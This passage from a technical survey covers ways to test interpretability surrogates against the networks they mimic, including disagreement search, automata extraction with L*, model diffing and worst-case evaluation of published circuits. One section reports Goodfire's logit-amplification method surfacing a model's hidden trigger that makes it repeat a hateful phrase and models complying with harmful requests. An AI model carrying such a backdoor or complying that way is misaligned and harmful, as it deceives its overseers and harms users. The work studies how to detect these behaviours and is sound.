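The first two terms keep f at label c while pushing g away from it. The search picks at random which network to push away. The last term, n(x), is the output of a hidden neuron that no test input has activated. Raising n(x) activates parts of the network that earlier tests missed, so that the search doesn't keep finding versions of the same disagreement.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on images, driving video, PDF files and Android apps, and found a disagreement within a second on average, using a laptop. In three runs on handwritten digits, the neuron term made the images more varied but reduced the number of disagreements, in one run from 871 to 776. They measured variety by how much the pixels had changed from the seed, so the result doesn't show that the search found more kinds of disagreement.

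Another of their experiments is more relevant to surrogates. They trained slightly different versions of a small digit classifier, counted the steps needed to find a first disagreement with the original, and averaged the counts over 100 seeds.

| How the second network differed | Average steps to a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 training image | none found in 1,000 |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
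| 5 passes through the training data | 454 |
| 40 passes through the training data | 210 |
| 1 filter per layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per layer | 19 |

The more alike the networks were, the longer the search took. A search that easily finds disagreements with a poor surrogate may therefore miss those that remain with a better one, if it runs on the same budget.

Later tools applied the idea to other pairs of models. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) describes one of them, TensorFuzz, which looks for disagreements between a network and its quantized version, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits. Like a surrogate, a quantized network is a simpler model meant to behave like the original, though it isn't easy to interpret.

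### When the surrogate has no useful gradient

A decision tree's output changes only when the input crosses one of its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But if every split compares one input feature with a threshold, each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs and gives them all the same label. The tester can search each box in turn for an input that f labels differently. This search needs only f's gradient.

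For example, suppose a tree approves a loan whenever income is above $40,000, while the network approves it when income minus half of debt is above $30,000. Debts range from zero to $100,000. In the tree's "approve" region, the search moves toward lower income and higher debt, and finds that the network rejects someone with an income of $41,000 and a debt of $100,000. In the "reject" region, it moves toward higher income and lower debt, and finds that the network approves someone with an income of $39,000 and no debt. A real network's score would have more local optima, so the search would need several starting points in each region.

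Another option is to relax the tree by replacing each yes-or-no question with a gradual one. "Is income above $40,000?" becomes

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(income − 40,000)/τ)),

where τ sets how gradual the change is. With τ at 5,000, an income of 41,000 gives s = 0.55, so the relaxed tree goes 55% of the way toward approval. The search can now follow a gradient from one leaf to another. A disagreement with the relaxed tree doesn't count by itself, so the tester must run the original tree on whatever the search finds.

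An automaton also groups strings by the state they lead to, and it gives the same answer to every string in a group. If the network accepts one string in a group and rejects another, the automaton must be wrong about one of them. Weiss and colleagues use a simplified map of the network's states to guide their search for such strings.

Mutation search doesn't use the surrogate's structure. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares networks with compressed versions, some of which have integer weights and therefore no gradients. Its program, DFLARE, starts from a test image on which the two models agree, applies a random change such as noise, blur or altered pixels, and runs both models. If the labels differ, it stops. Otherwise it compares the new image with the best one so far, mainly by the gap between the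 two models' top probabilities. If the gaps are nearly equal, it chooses an image that has produced a new pair of outputs. It also tracks which kinds of change have widened the gap and uses those more often.

DFLARE found a disagreement from every seed for all 21 pairs of models, using about 25 queries on average, each a single run of both models. For three of the pairs, Tian and colleagues also counted the disagreements on the ordinary test set.

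| Original network | Disagreements among 10,000 test images | Average queries for DFLARE to find one |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 9 | 84 |
| LeNet-5 | 5 | 117 |
| ResNet-20 | 62 | 30 |

A tester drawing test images at random would need about 2,000 queries on average to find a disagreement between LeNet-5 and its compressed version. The comparison isn't quite fair, since DFLARE's images are noisier or blurrier than the test images. Still, a compressed network can agree with the original on 99.95% of test images and have a disagreement close to every seed the search tried.

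An earlier program, DiffChaser, scored images by how unsure either model was and ignored the difference between the two. It needed about 3,600 queries on average, and on three large photograph classifiers it found a disagreement within three minutes for only 12% to 21% of seeds. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the score, although DiffChaser also evolves a population of images at once, which takes more queries.

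Searching for inputs that fool one model is a poor way to find inputs on which two models disagree. In a preliminary test, Tian and colleagues made adversarial examples for three compressed digit classifiers. On average, only 18.6 out of 10,000 examples made the compressed model and the original give different labels.

A mutation search depends on its seeds, because it only explores variations of them. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by searching the inputs of an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The program evolves a population of these lists, favoring those whose pictures make the two classifiers disagree and differ from the pictures already found. On eight pairs of classifiers, it found about four times as many disagreements as a leading mutation-based program with the same budget. It can't find disagreements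 on pictures that the generator never makes, so it needs a generator that covers the input domain.

### Searching over text

Words are discrete, so a search over text can't adjust a word slightly to increase the disagreement. It has to replace the word with another, and the number of possible texts is enormous.

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) searched for eight-word sentences on which nine language models disagreed, using a vocabulary of 29,157 words. That vocabulary allows about 5 × 10^35 eight-word sequences, but only 233,248 ways to change a single word in a given sentence. Their search started with a natural sentence and replaced words one at a time to make it less probable under one model without making it less probable under another. They then switched the two models' roles and repeated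 the search from the same sentence.

The search started from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and lowered the sentence's probability under the model GPT-2, ending at "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". The model ELECTRA assigned the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. Keeping one model's probability from falling makes it easier to see what changed than letting both move freely.

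In random pairs of natural sentences, all the models tended to prefer the same sentence, and none was significantly better at predicting which one people would choose. Pairs selected or written to divide the models revealed large differences between them. For example, GPT-2 preferred "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" to "You can reach his stories on an instant", while another model, RoBERTa, and all ten people who saw the pair preferred the second sentence. GPT-2 still matched people's choices best overall.

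For a circuit, the tester can search for prompts that increase the KL divergence between the circuit's and the network's next-token probabilities. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt has about a million possible single-token replacements. Trying them all would take about a million runs of both models per step, so the search can use a gradient to narrow them down. A language model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient gives the direction in which to move that vector to increase the divergence. The search ranks the replacements by how far they move the vector in that direction, then runs both models on the best-ranked ones. The ranking is approximate because the gradient describes small changes to the vector, and replacing a token makes a large one. With resample ablation, the search can also change the corrupted input.

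Replacing one word can also change a surrogate's description of the network without much changing the network's output. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such changes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a small set of active features, which people then label with concepts. In three open language models, changing a single token could replace most of the strongest features, leaving an overlap of roughly 20% to 30% with the original set.

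To see whether the network's own activations had changed as much, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read one broad concept from them, such as whether a news headline was about business. After the changes, the classifiers missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and usually less than 2.5. The activations must have changed somewhat, because the autoencoder computes its features from them, but the classifiers could still read the concept.

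Some of this instability appears without a search. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap by about 30% on average, although it never switched on or off any of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked. An explanation that lists the strongest features may therefore change with the wording, even if the meaning stays the same. They expect transcoders to have the same weakness but did not test them.

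### Language models that propose inputs

Swapping words one at a time often produces strange sentences, and repeated searches may keep finding the same fault. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes both problems and instead trains language models to write whole prompts that bring out a given behavior in another model. To find disagreements this way, a tester could reward the prompt-writing model for the discrepancy between f and g.

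If the surrogate is a short program or a list of rules, a language model can also read it and look for cases the surrogate handles badly. *BACE* (2026) does something similar with two candidate programs that have behaved identically so far. It gives a language model both programs and the tests they pass, and prompts it to write a script that generates inputs on which the programs are likely to differ. It then runs both programs on those inputs and keeps any that give different outputs. With a surrogate, the language model could read only g, since f is unreadable.

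Other methods look for patterns in the differences between two language models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes one that collects both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model lists the differences for each prompt, the method groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis. The method then evaluates the hypotheses on a separate set of 500 prompts. It was competitive with a method that compares the features of a sparse autoencoder.

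In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) search a body of text for groups of words that one model predicts better than another. They found differences as specific as the word "were" in "if you were", which an average over the whole text would hide. For testing a surrogate, such a pattern is more useful than a single counterexample, because the tester can write new inputs that fit it and measure how often the surrogate and the original network disagree on them.

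A language model shown a few dozen pairs of answers can easily find a pattern that isn't there. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) therefore splits the prompts into two sets. The language model is typically given 20 pairs of answers from the first set and proposes a difference, which the method then tests statistically on the second set. The paper splits by prompt because two answers to the same prompt can be nearly identical, and putting one in each set would make the test too easy to pass.

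These methods don't need a list of faults to look for. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, tests written by people only cover risks that people have already thought of. But a search that starts from ordinary prompts will probably miss a disagreement that only appears on very unusual prompts.

### Amplifying the difference

Two language models can differ slightly on many prompts without giving visibly different answers. In August 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire published a way to make such differences easier to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares a model before and after a round of training. At each token, it takes the two models' logits, the scores they turn into probabilities, and calculates

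amplified logits = after + α(after − before),

where α is a positive number. It samples the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's probability under the newer model by (P_after/P_before)^α and then rescales so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a harmful token has a probability of 0.1% before training and 1% after. With α = 1, amplification raises this to about 9%. The effect can build up over a sentence, because each unusual token makes further unusual tokens more likely.

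Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 samples. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. In another test, a model had a hidden trigger that made it repeat a hateful phrase. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about one in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to one in 50. In a third test, a model 5% of the way through a round of training refused a harmful request in all 50,000 samples taken without amplification, but complied once in 25 samples with it. By the end of training, the model complied about once in 100 samples without amplification.

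A tester could apply this to a surrogate that predicts tokens, such as a circuit, by using f's logits in place of "after" and g's in place of "before". The samples would then favor text to which f assigns a higher probability than g does, and swapping f and g would reverse this. The tester can also use each sampled text as a new input and measure the KL divergence at each token. The tester has to supply the prompt, because the method doesn't search for one.

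Rare differences stay rare if α is too small, but raising it too far makes the text incoherent. The right value depends on how far apart the two models' logits are. Goodfire used 0.3 in the medical test and 20 in the test of partly trained models. A surrogate may differ from its network much more than a model differs from its own earlier version, so it may need a smaller α.

Goodfire warns that amplification detects rare behavior but overstates how common it is. In principle, a tester could correct for this with importance sampling weights, since each sampled token's probability is known under both the amplified and the ordinary model. But those weights can vary enormously over a long text, so the estimate may be poor.

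Amplification also requires the two models' outputs to differ on the input being tried. The models with hidden triggers occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger, and Goodfire notes that a perfect one never would. In the twenty-bit example, f and g give identical outputs on every input but one, so amplifying their difference on any other input has no effect.

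## Can counterexamples be used to repair the surrogate?

A counterexample shows that a surrogate is wrong and gives the output it should have produced. Researchers use this to repair surrogates in rounds. A learning algorithm builds a surrogate, and a search looks for an input on which the surrogate and the network disagree. The algorithm adds that input and the network's output to its data, then builds a new surrogate. The loop ends when the search finds no disagreement or time runs out.

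The simplest repair is to store the counterexample as an exception. That would be enough in the twenty-bit example, where the surrogate had only one fault. But a counterexample is usually one of many similar inputs on which the surrogate is wrong, and storing it would leave the rest uncorrected. A useful repair also corrects the surrogate's answers on inputs that nobody has tried.

Loops like this come from several fields. One is exact learning, in which an algorithm identifies a rule by asking a teacher questions, as in Angluin's work on automata. Another is software verification, where counterexample-guided abstraction refinement replaces a large program with a coarse model. If the model contains a path to an error, the verifier checks that path on the real program. If the error isn't real, the model was too coarse, and the verifier makes it finer at that point. In program synthesis, one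 procedure proposes a program that handles all the examples so far, and another looks for an input on which the program fails. That input becomes the next example.

The method that Weiss and colleagues used to extract automata from recurrent networks combines Angluin's algorithm with abstraction refinement.

### How L* learns an automaton

Angluin's algorithm, L*, relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever ending is added to both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. As *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states the theorem, a language is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognize it, if and only if its strings fall into finitely many groups of equivalent strings. The smallest automaton has one state per group, so L* only has to find the groups.

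L* does this with a table whose rows are beginnings and whose columns are endings. Each cell records whether the beginning followed by the ending is in the language. In the earlier example, the language of strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row, L* starts with the empty string as its only row and only column. The empty string, "0" and "1" are all in the language, so these beginnings look alike, and L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every string.

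The teacher returns the counterexample "000". In one common version of the algorithm, L* now adds the endings of this string as columns. It then asks about more strings, adding a row whenever it finds a beginning with a new pattern of answers. (The ending "000" gives a column of rejections, which the table below leaves out.)

| Beginning | Nothing added | "0" added | "00" added |
|---|---|---|---|
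| empty | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

The four rows all differ, so the new automaton has four states. Appending a 1 to any of the first three beginnings leads back to the first row's pattern, and appending any symbol to the fourth leaves its pattern unchanged. This is the correct automaton for the language, and a single counterexample has corrected the surrogate's answers on infinitely many strings.

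If the language is regular and the teacher always answers correctly, L* is guaranteed to find the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the size of that automaton and the length of the counterexamples.

### A recurrent network as the teacher

Running the network on a string shows L* whether the network accepts it, but no single run can answer an equivalence query, which covers every string. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second automaton, a rough model of the network, from the network's hidden states. They divide the space of possible state vectors into cells and treat each cell as one state. To find where a symbol leads from a cell, they take one state vector in that cell, feed the network the symbol and note which cell the new vector falls in.

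L*'s proposal and the map are two hypotheses about the same network. Where they differ, at least one is wrong, and running the network shows which. The search explores both together, starting from the empty string and moving to longer ones, and checks for two kinds of conflict.

- **The proposal and the network give different answers on a string.** The search returns this string to L* as a counterexample.
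- **Two strings lead to the same cell of the map but to different states of the proposal.** L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so some ending must separate those two states. The search appends that ending to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network contradicts the proposal on either one, that string is a counterexample. If the network agrees with the proposal on both, the map was wrong to put the two original strings in one cell, and the search splits the cell.

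To split a cell, the method fits a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves a wide margin around its boundary. Each split adds only one cell, so the map stays small enough to search quickly. Every counterexample has been confirmed on the network, so none is a false alarm. Every state of the final automaton also reflects a difference in the network's behavior on actual strings.

### One round on balanced parentheses

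Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, to recognize strings of letters and parentheses in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. Both classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

Early in the GRU's extraction, L* proposed an automaton that accepts parentheses nested to depth one. Its three states are "nothing open", "one open" and a dead end. The search returned the counterexample "(())" after 1.2 seconds. Weiss and colleagues don't list the conflicts behind each counterexample, but this one could have arisen as follows.

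Suppose the map puts "(" and "((" in the same cell, but the proposal sends "(" to "one open" and "((" to the dead end. The ending ")" separates those two states, because the proposal accepts "()" and rejects "(()". The network agrees on both strings, so the search splits the cell.

Now suppose the map puts "(" and "(()" in the same cell, which would make sense because both leave one parenthesis open. The proposal again sends "(" to "one open" and "(()" to the dead end. If we append ")" to each, the proposal accepts "()" and rejects "(())", but the network accepts both, so "(())" is a counterexample. L* adds a state for two open parentheses, and its next proposal handles every string nested to depth two, including "a(b(c)d)". The next counterexample, "((()))", raises the depth to three.

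For comparison, Weiss and colleagues ran L* with random strings in place of the guided search, trying up to 1,000 of each length. They limited each extraction to 400 seconds.

| Network | Agreement, guided search | Agreement, random search | Nesting depth, guided search | Nesting depth, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

Random search did badly because random strings almost never contain nested, balanced parentheses. Its last counterexample for the GRU was "(()i)ma", which took 32.6 seconds to find. Only about one in 22,000 random strings of that length is balanced with nesting of depth two or more.

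The agreement figures come from the training strings, on which the networks make no mistakes. The figures therefore show how well the automaton matches the network where the network is right, but not whether it copies the network's errors.

Random search can be good enough on easier languages. In a longer version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues tested seven standard languages with at most five states each. Random strings recovered all seven in about ten seconds each, while the guided search took under one second. The guided search matters most when counterexamples are rare.

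### Faults in the network

Some counterexamples also reveal a fault in the network. The second-to-last one for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. To match the network, the next automaton also had to accept it, so it no longer described balanced parentheses to any depth.

Such a fault can appear late in the search, as it did with another of their networks. This network was trained to recognize strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them. It scored 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the intended seven-state automaton. The search ran for another 85 seconds before finding that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the search had stopped after a minute, the tester would have concluded that the network had learned the language perfectly.

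By the end of the 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on all the training strings and on more than 99.9% of random ones. It describes the network better than the seven-state automaton does, so someone who wants to predict the network needs the larger one. Someone who wants to recover the rule behind the data might still prefer the seven-state automaton, because it describes the language better.

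The results were even worse for the email network from earlier, which had perfect training and test scores but accepted "25.net". After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that classified the training strings little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can describe what this network learned. Random search found no counterexamples in 400 seconds, apart from one valid address that they had supplied at the start.

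### Transformers and other models

Transformers don't carry a state from one symbol to the next, so it isn't obvious what the map should divide into cells. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) run the transformer on the whole string and use the activations just before the final output layer as the state. They extract Moore machines, automata that can give each state any label instead of only "accept" or "reject", so they can also study transformers trained on tasks other than accepting or rejecting strings, such as predicting which symbols may come next.

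They trained small one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100, scoring the last ten positions. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds. The table covers four of their seven languages, with results averaged over three transformers per language.

| Language | Transformer correct | Machine agrees with transformer | Intended machine extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
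| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a row of three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Odd number of 1s | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

The last row shows that the search can miss disagreements. In two of the three runs, it ended in a fraction of a second without finding one, and the extraction returned the intended machine. But the transformers had learned the rule only for short strings, and made their first mistake after 17 symbols on average. On long strings, the extracted machines predicted the transformers' outputs about as well as random guessing. The search starts with short strings, and probably stopped before it reached any on which the transformers failed.

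Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method extracts the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. This is weaker than fidelity, because the method can also extract the correct machine when the transformer hasn't learned the language.

Extraction worked better when it exposed a simple mistake. Some transformers were trained only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of only 1s, these transformers got none of the last ten positions right on a test set that included other strings, but the extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly. The machines lacked the dead-end state for strings that already contain a symbol other than 1. The training data contained no such strings, so the transformers never learned to treat them differently.

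*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then applies the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states then correspond to the recurrent network's states rather than the transformer's. The search can also miss strings on which the automaton and the transformer disagree, because it compares the automaton with the recurrent network instead.

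Other work has changed the search or the learner. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud divide the network's states with hyperplanes. Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, apply automata learning to the strategies of agents built on language models. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses a language model as the learner, which proposes regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings). The target is a known regular language, so existing software can decide equivalence exactly. The method groups similar counterexamples into one pattern and accepts a repair only if it handles every string that fits the pattern, which prevents the language model from patching strings one at a time.

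### Loops for decision trees

A decision tree can go through the same loop of finding inputs on which it disagrees with the network, adding them to the training data and growing the tree again. If the tree imitates an agent that acts over many steps, such as a game player or a robot, its mistakes also change which inputs come next. If it picks the network's action 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will depart from the network at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. It may then reach situations that the network never gets into, so data from the network's runs contains no examples of them.

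An algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, fills this gap. It runs the current tree, records the situations the tree reaches and labels each one with the action the network would have taken. It adds these examples to the data, refits the tree and repeats. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses DAgger to build trees that imitate agents in simple simulated worlds. A language model then takes the tree's path to a particular decision and writes an explanation of the agent's action.

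DAgger relies on the tree's mistakes to lead to situations where more mistakes are likely, rather than maximizing disagreement. It will therefore miss a disagreement in any situation that neither the tree nor the network reaches on its own.

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) grow a tree while its teacher, a language model, is in use. Their system helps a simulated warehouse robot when it gets stuck. Every two seconds, the system receives a report on the robot's situation and decides whether the robot should wait, plan a new route, call a human or do something else. If the tree has a trusted rule for the situation, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system uses the language model's answer and trains the tree on it.

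Each report has 13 features in a fixed order, including how long the robot has been stopped and what is blocking it. A new rule usually tests only the first three. If the teacher later gives a different answer in a situation the rule covers, the system finds the first feature on which the two reports differ and splits the rule there. The tree therefore gets deeper only where the teacher has contradicted it. After 200 training layouts, the final trees had about 30 rules, and people can read and check them.

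The system treats a rule as trusted once the teacher has confirmed it in two separate episodes. The tree then handles the reports that rule covers without calling the teacher, which is why calls fell from 1.8 per episode to 0.1. But without those calls, the teacher's answers can't contradict a trusted rule, even if it is too broad. Keeping the surrogate faithful would require calling the teacher on some of the reports that trusted rules cover.

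The system can also retire a trusted rule when its interventions turn out not to help. After each episode, it replays the simulation without a given intervention to see whether the robot needed it. The teacher's first rule for a pedestrian in the way was to wait. In all three training runs, replays showed ten of these waits to be unnecessary or harmful by the sixth episode, and the system retired the rule. The robot then performed better, but the tree differed more from what its teacher had said. When the robot drove the same layout repeatedly, the teacher sometimes taught the retired rule again.

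Ceder and colleagues judged the tree by how well the robot performed rather than by how often the tree matched the teacher. On 20 new layouts, the trees ended an average of 18.3 correctly without help from the language model, compared with 16.3 for the language model alone. Part of the difference may come from speed, since the language model's answers took effect about eight control cycles after the report and the tree's after one.

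### The cost of repair

A surrogate that grows with every counterexample can become as hard to read as the network. L* is especially prone to this because it doesn't tolerate noise. If the network's outputs for two beginnings differ when the same ending is added to both, L* gives the beginnings separate states, even if the difference is a quirk that affects almost no other strings.

Weiss and colleagues measured the growth on networks that had learned their languages imperfectly. The languages had ten states and ten symbols, and one group of LSTMs got only 74% of test strings right. Extractions from this group gave the following averages.

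| Time limit | Counterexamples | States in the automaton | Agreement on strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 5.9 | 116 | 85% |
| 200 seconds | 7.5 | 300 | 86% |
| 1,000 seconds | 9.1 | 810 | 90% |

Given 20 times as long to run, L* produced an automaton that was seven times larger and scored five percentage points higher. Most of the time went into updating L*'s table, and in every 1,000-second run a single update took more than five minutes. Equivalence queries, which find the counterexamples, took less than 1.5 seconds on average. Long counterexamples often made the automaton much larger without improving it on other inputs, so the search returns the shortest one available.

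The winning entry in a competition on extracting simple models from networks produced an even larger automaton (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023, *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*). For one network, an automaton with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12%, and one with 7,708 states had a rate of 0.075%. The extra states correct fewer than five answers in every 10,000, and people are unlikely to read an automaton of that size. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that this network had learned something like nested parentheses, which no finite automaton can match to every depth.

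One remedy is to ignore small differences. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to language models, which give probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting. When the algorithm compares two prefixes, it allows their next-symbol probabilities to differ by up to a set tolerance. This limits how much the automaton grows because of noise, but it may also merge states whose differences matter.

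Trees have a similar problem when their splits don't match the shape of the network's boundary. In the loan example, the network approves an application when income minus half of debt is above $30,000. A tree that compares one quantity at a time with a threshold can only approximate this sloping boundary with steps. Suppose incomes and debts are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and the tree divides debt into equal bands, each with its own income threshold.

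| Debt bands | Leaves in the tree | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.25% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.125% |

Making the tree ten times larger reduces the disagreement rate by a factor of ten but never to zero, so a search will always find another counterexample near the line. At some point it is better to change the kind of surrogate, here by letting the tree split on income minus half of debt.

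*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the network does compute a small tree. If simple linear functions of the network's activations give the tree's intermediate steps, an algorithm can recover the tree in polynomial time when the inputs are uniformly random bits. The best earlier algorithm for such inputs used only the network's outputs and needed somewhat more than polynomial time. Boix-Adserà also notes that networks can learn functions that no small tree represents. Repairing the surrogate cannot produce a small tree that matches the network in that case.

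Keeping the surrogate small causes a different problem. A tree with a fixed number of leaves can't match the network everywhere, so correcting its answers on the counterexamples may make it wrong on other inputs. Suppose the training data contains 9,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 counterexamples from a region that almost never comes up in use. A change to the tree that corrects 600 counterexamples and breaks 300 ordinary answers lowers the disagreement rate on the training data by three percentage points, but raises it in ordinary use by about 3.3 points.

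The tester could reduce the counterexamples' weight to match how often such inputs occur. But then they will have little effect on the tree, and the maximum disagreement will stay the same. A small surrogate may be unable to do well on both the average and the worst case, so its maker has to decide which matters more. Measuring fidelity on a separate sample of ordinary inputs after each round at least shows how much the repairs reduce it.

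### When the search gives up too early

The loop stops when the search finds no counterexample, so a weak search can leave a poor surrogate in place. Weiss and colleagues showed this by removing two safeguards from their method: making the first split of the map much finer than the later ones, and testing each proposal on a few extra strings before accepting it. Without them, the method usually accepted the first automaton that L* proposed, because the map and the automaton were both so crude that they didn't conflict. These automata typically had about two states, although the languages needed five or ten, and matched the networks on only 54% to 75% of strings.

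The results were much better with the safeguards. Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks on 30 random languages of five or ten states. In every setting where the networks had perfect test scores, the extracted automata matched them on all the random strings tried, which were up to 1,000 symbols long.

A different search may still find faults that the first one missed. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) generated test strings with a software engineering method guided by the proposed automaton, and found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had produced. In the later competition, Muškardin and colleagues extracted an 18-state automaton with an error rate of two strings in a million. A stronger search found many counterexamples to it, and correcting the automaton to handle them made it much larger.

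This is partly a selection effect. Each round removes faults that one search method can find, so the remaining faults are those it tends to miss. When that search finds no more counterexamples, this is weak evidence that no faults remain, so the repaired surrogate needs to be tested with a search that wasn't used for the repairs.

Weiss and colleagues point out that complete agreement between L*'s proposal and the map doesn't prove that the proposal matches the network. The map's transitions from each cell are based on a single state vector in that cell. The same symbol may lead elsewhere from another vector in the cell, and if the search never reaches that vector, neither automaton will reflect the difference.

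*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee. It proves that a special form of recurrent network can compute the attention mechanism of a decoder-only transformer exactly. It then approximates that network with a weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers, and bounds the approximation error. It also gives a procedure for testing whether the automaton's distribution over strings is identical to another distribution. So far, these guarantees apply only to a restricted type of transformer.

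## What happens when published circuits are tested on their worst inputs?

Researchers who publish a circuit usually report its average performance on prompts built from a template. For each of three well-known circuits in small language models, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the prompts on which the circuit's output differed most from the full model's.

The indirect object identification (IOI) task gives GPT-2 small a sentence like the one about Tiffany and Sean, which ends "Sean gave a basketball to", and the model should predict the name that appears only once. The docstring task gives a four-layer model a Python function whose documentation describes some of its parameters, and the model should predict the next parameter. The greater-than task gives GPT-2 small the text "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", and the model should predict a two-digit number higher than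 94.

For each task, the main run paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence on each pair. The corrupted input could differ from the clean one in everything the template lets vary. The researchers who found the circuits had used more similar pairs. In IOI, for example, both sentences mentioned the same place and object, and only the names differed. In a separate run, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the inputs this way too.

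| Circuit | Free pairing: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Original pairing: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the network assigns a name a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit assigns that name a probability of 55%. At a divergence of 5.15 the circuit's probability is 0.6%, and at 14.64 it is about 4 in 10 million.

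With free pairing, the IOI circuit is far from the network on a typical pair, with a median divergence of 5.12. It is fairly close on average with the original pairing, but the divergence on the worst pair is 15 times the mean. The results with the original pairing are therefore the main reason to look beyond averages, because with free pairing the average alone is enough to reject the circuit.

### Is free pairing fair?

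Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing by citing the published explanation of the IOI circuit, in which some attention heads detect a repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. None of this depends on the place or the object, so it shouldn't matter if the components outside the circuit carry information about a drink in a garden instead of a basketball in a house.

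Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit in 2022, scored it by how strongly it favors one name over the other, whereas KL divergence covers every token. Components outside the circuit may affect whether the network predicts "Tiffany", "the" or "them", and under free pairing their activations come from a different scene. On the worst pair, the circuit's top token was "them", while the network strongly favored "Tiffany". This is a clear disagreement, but the circuit's top token wasn't the wrong name. The result counts against using the circuit to predict GPT-2's output, and less clearly against the narrower claim about how GPT-2 favors one name over the other.

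Some of the numbers for free pairing are also hard to reconcile. The paper lists the most likely tokens for the ten worst pairs in each task. For "Then, Allison and Kevin went to the school. Kevin gave a necklace to", the listed divergence is 13.50, yet the circuit and the network have the same top token, "Allison". GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the top token always has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the network is nearly certain of "Allison", the divergence can't be much more than about 11, and the listed scores suggest a value closer to 1. The greater-than list looks odd in the same way, because it gives divergences above 5 for ten pairs where the circuit and network share a top token. The divergences and the listed tokens probably come from different calculations. The lists for the original pairing show no such conflict, so those figures are safer to rely on.

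Neither run optimized anything. Both ranked random samples, so a search that climbed the divergence might find worse inputs, even within the same templates.

### Patterns in the worst inputs

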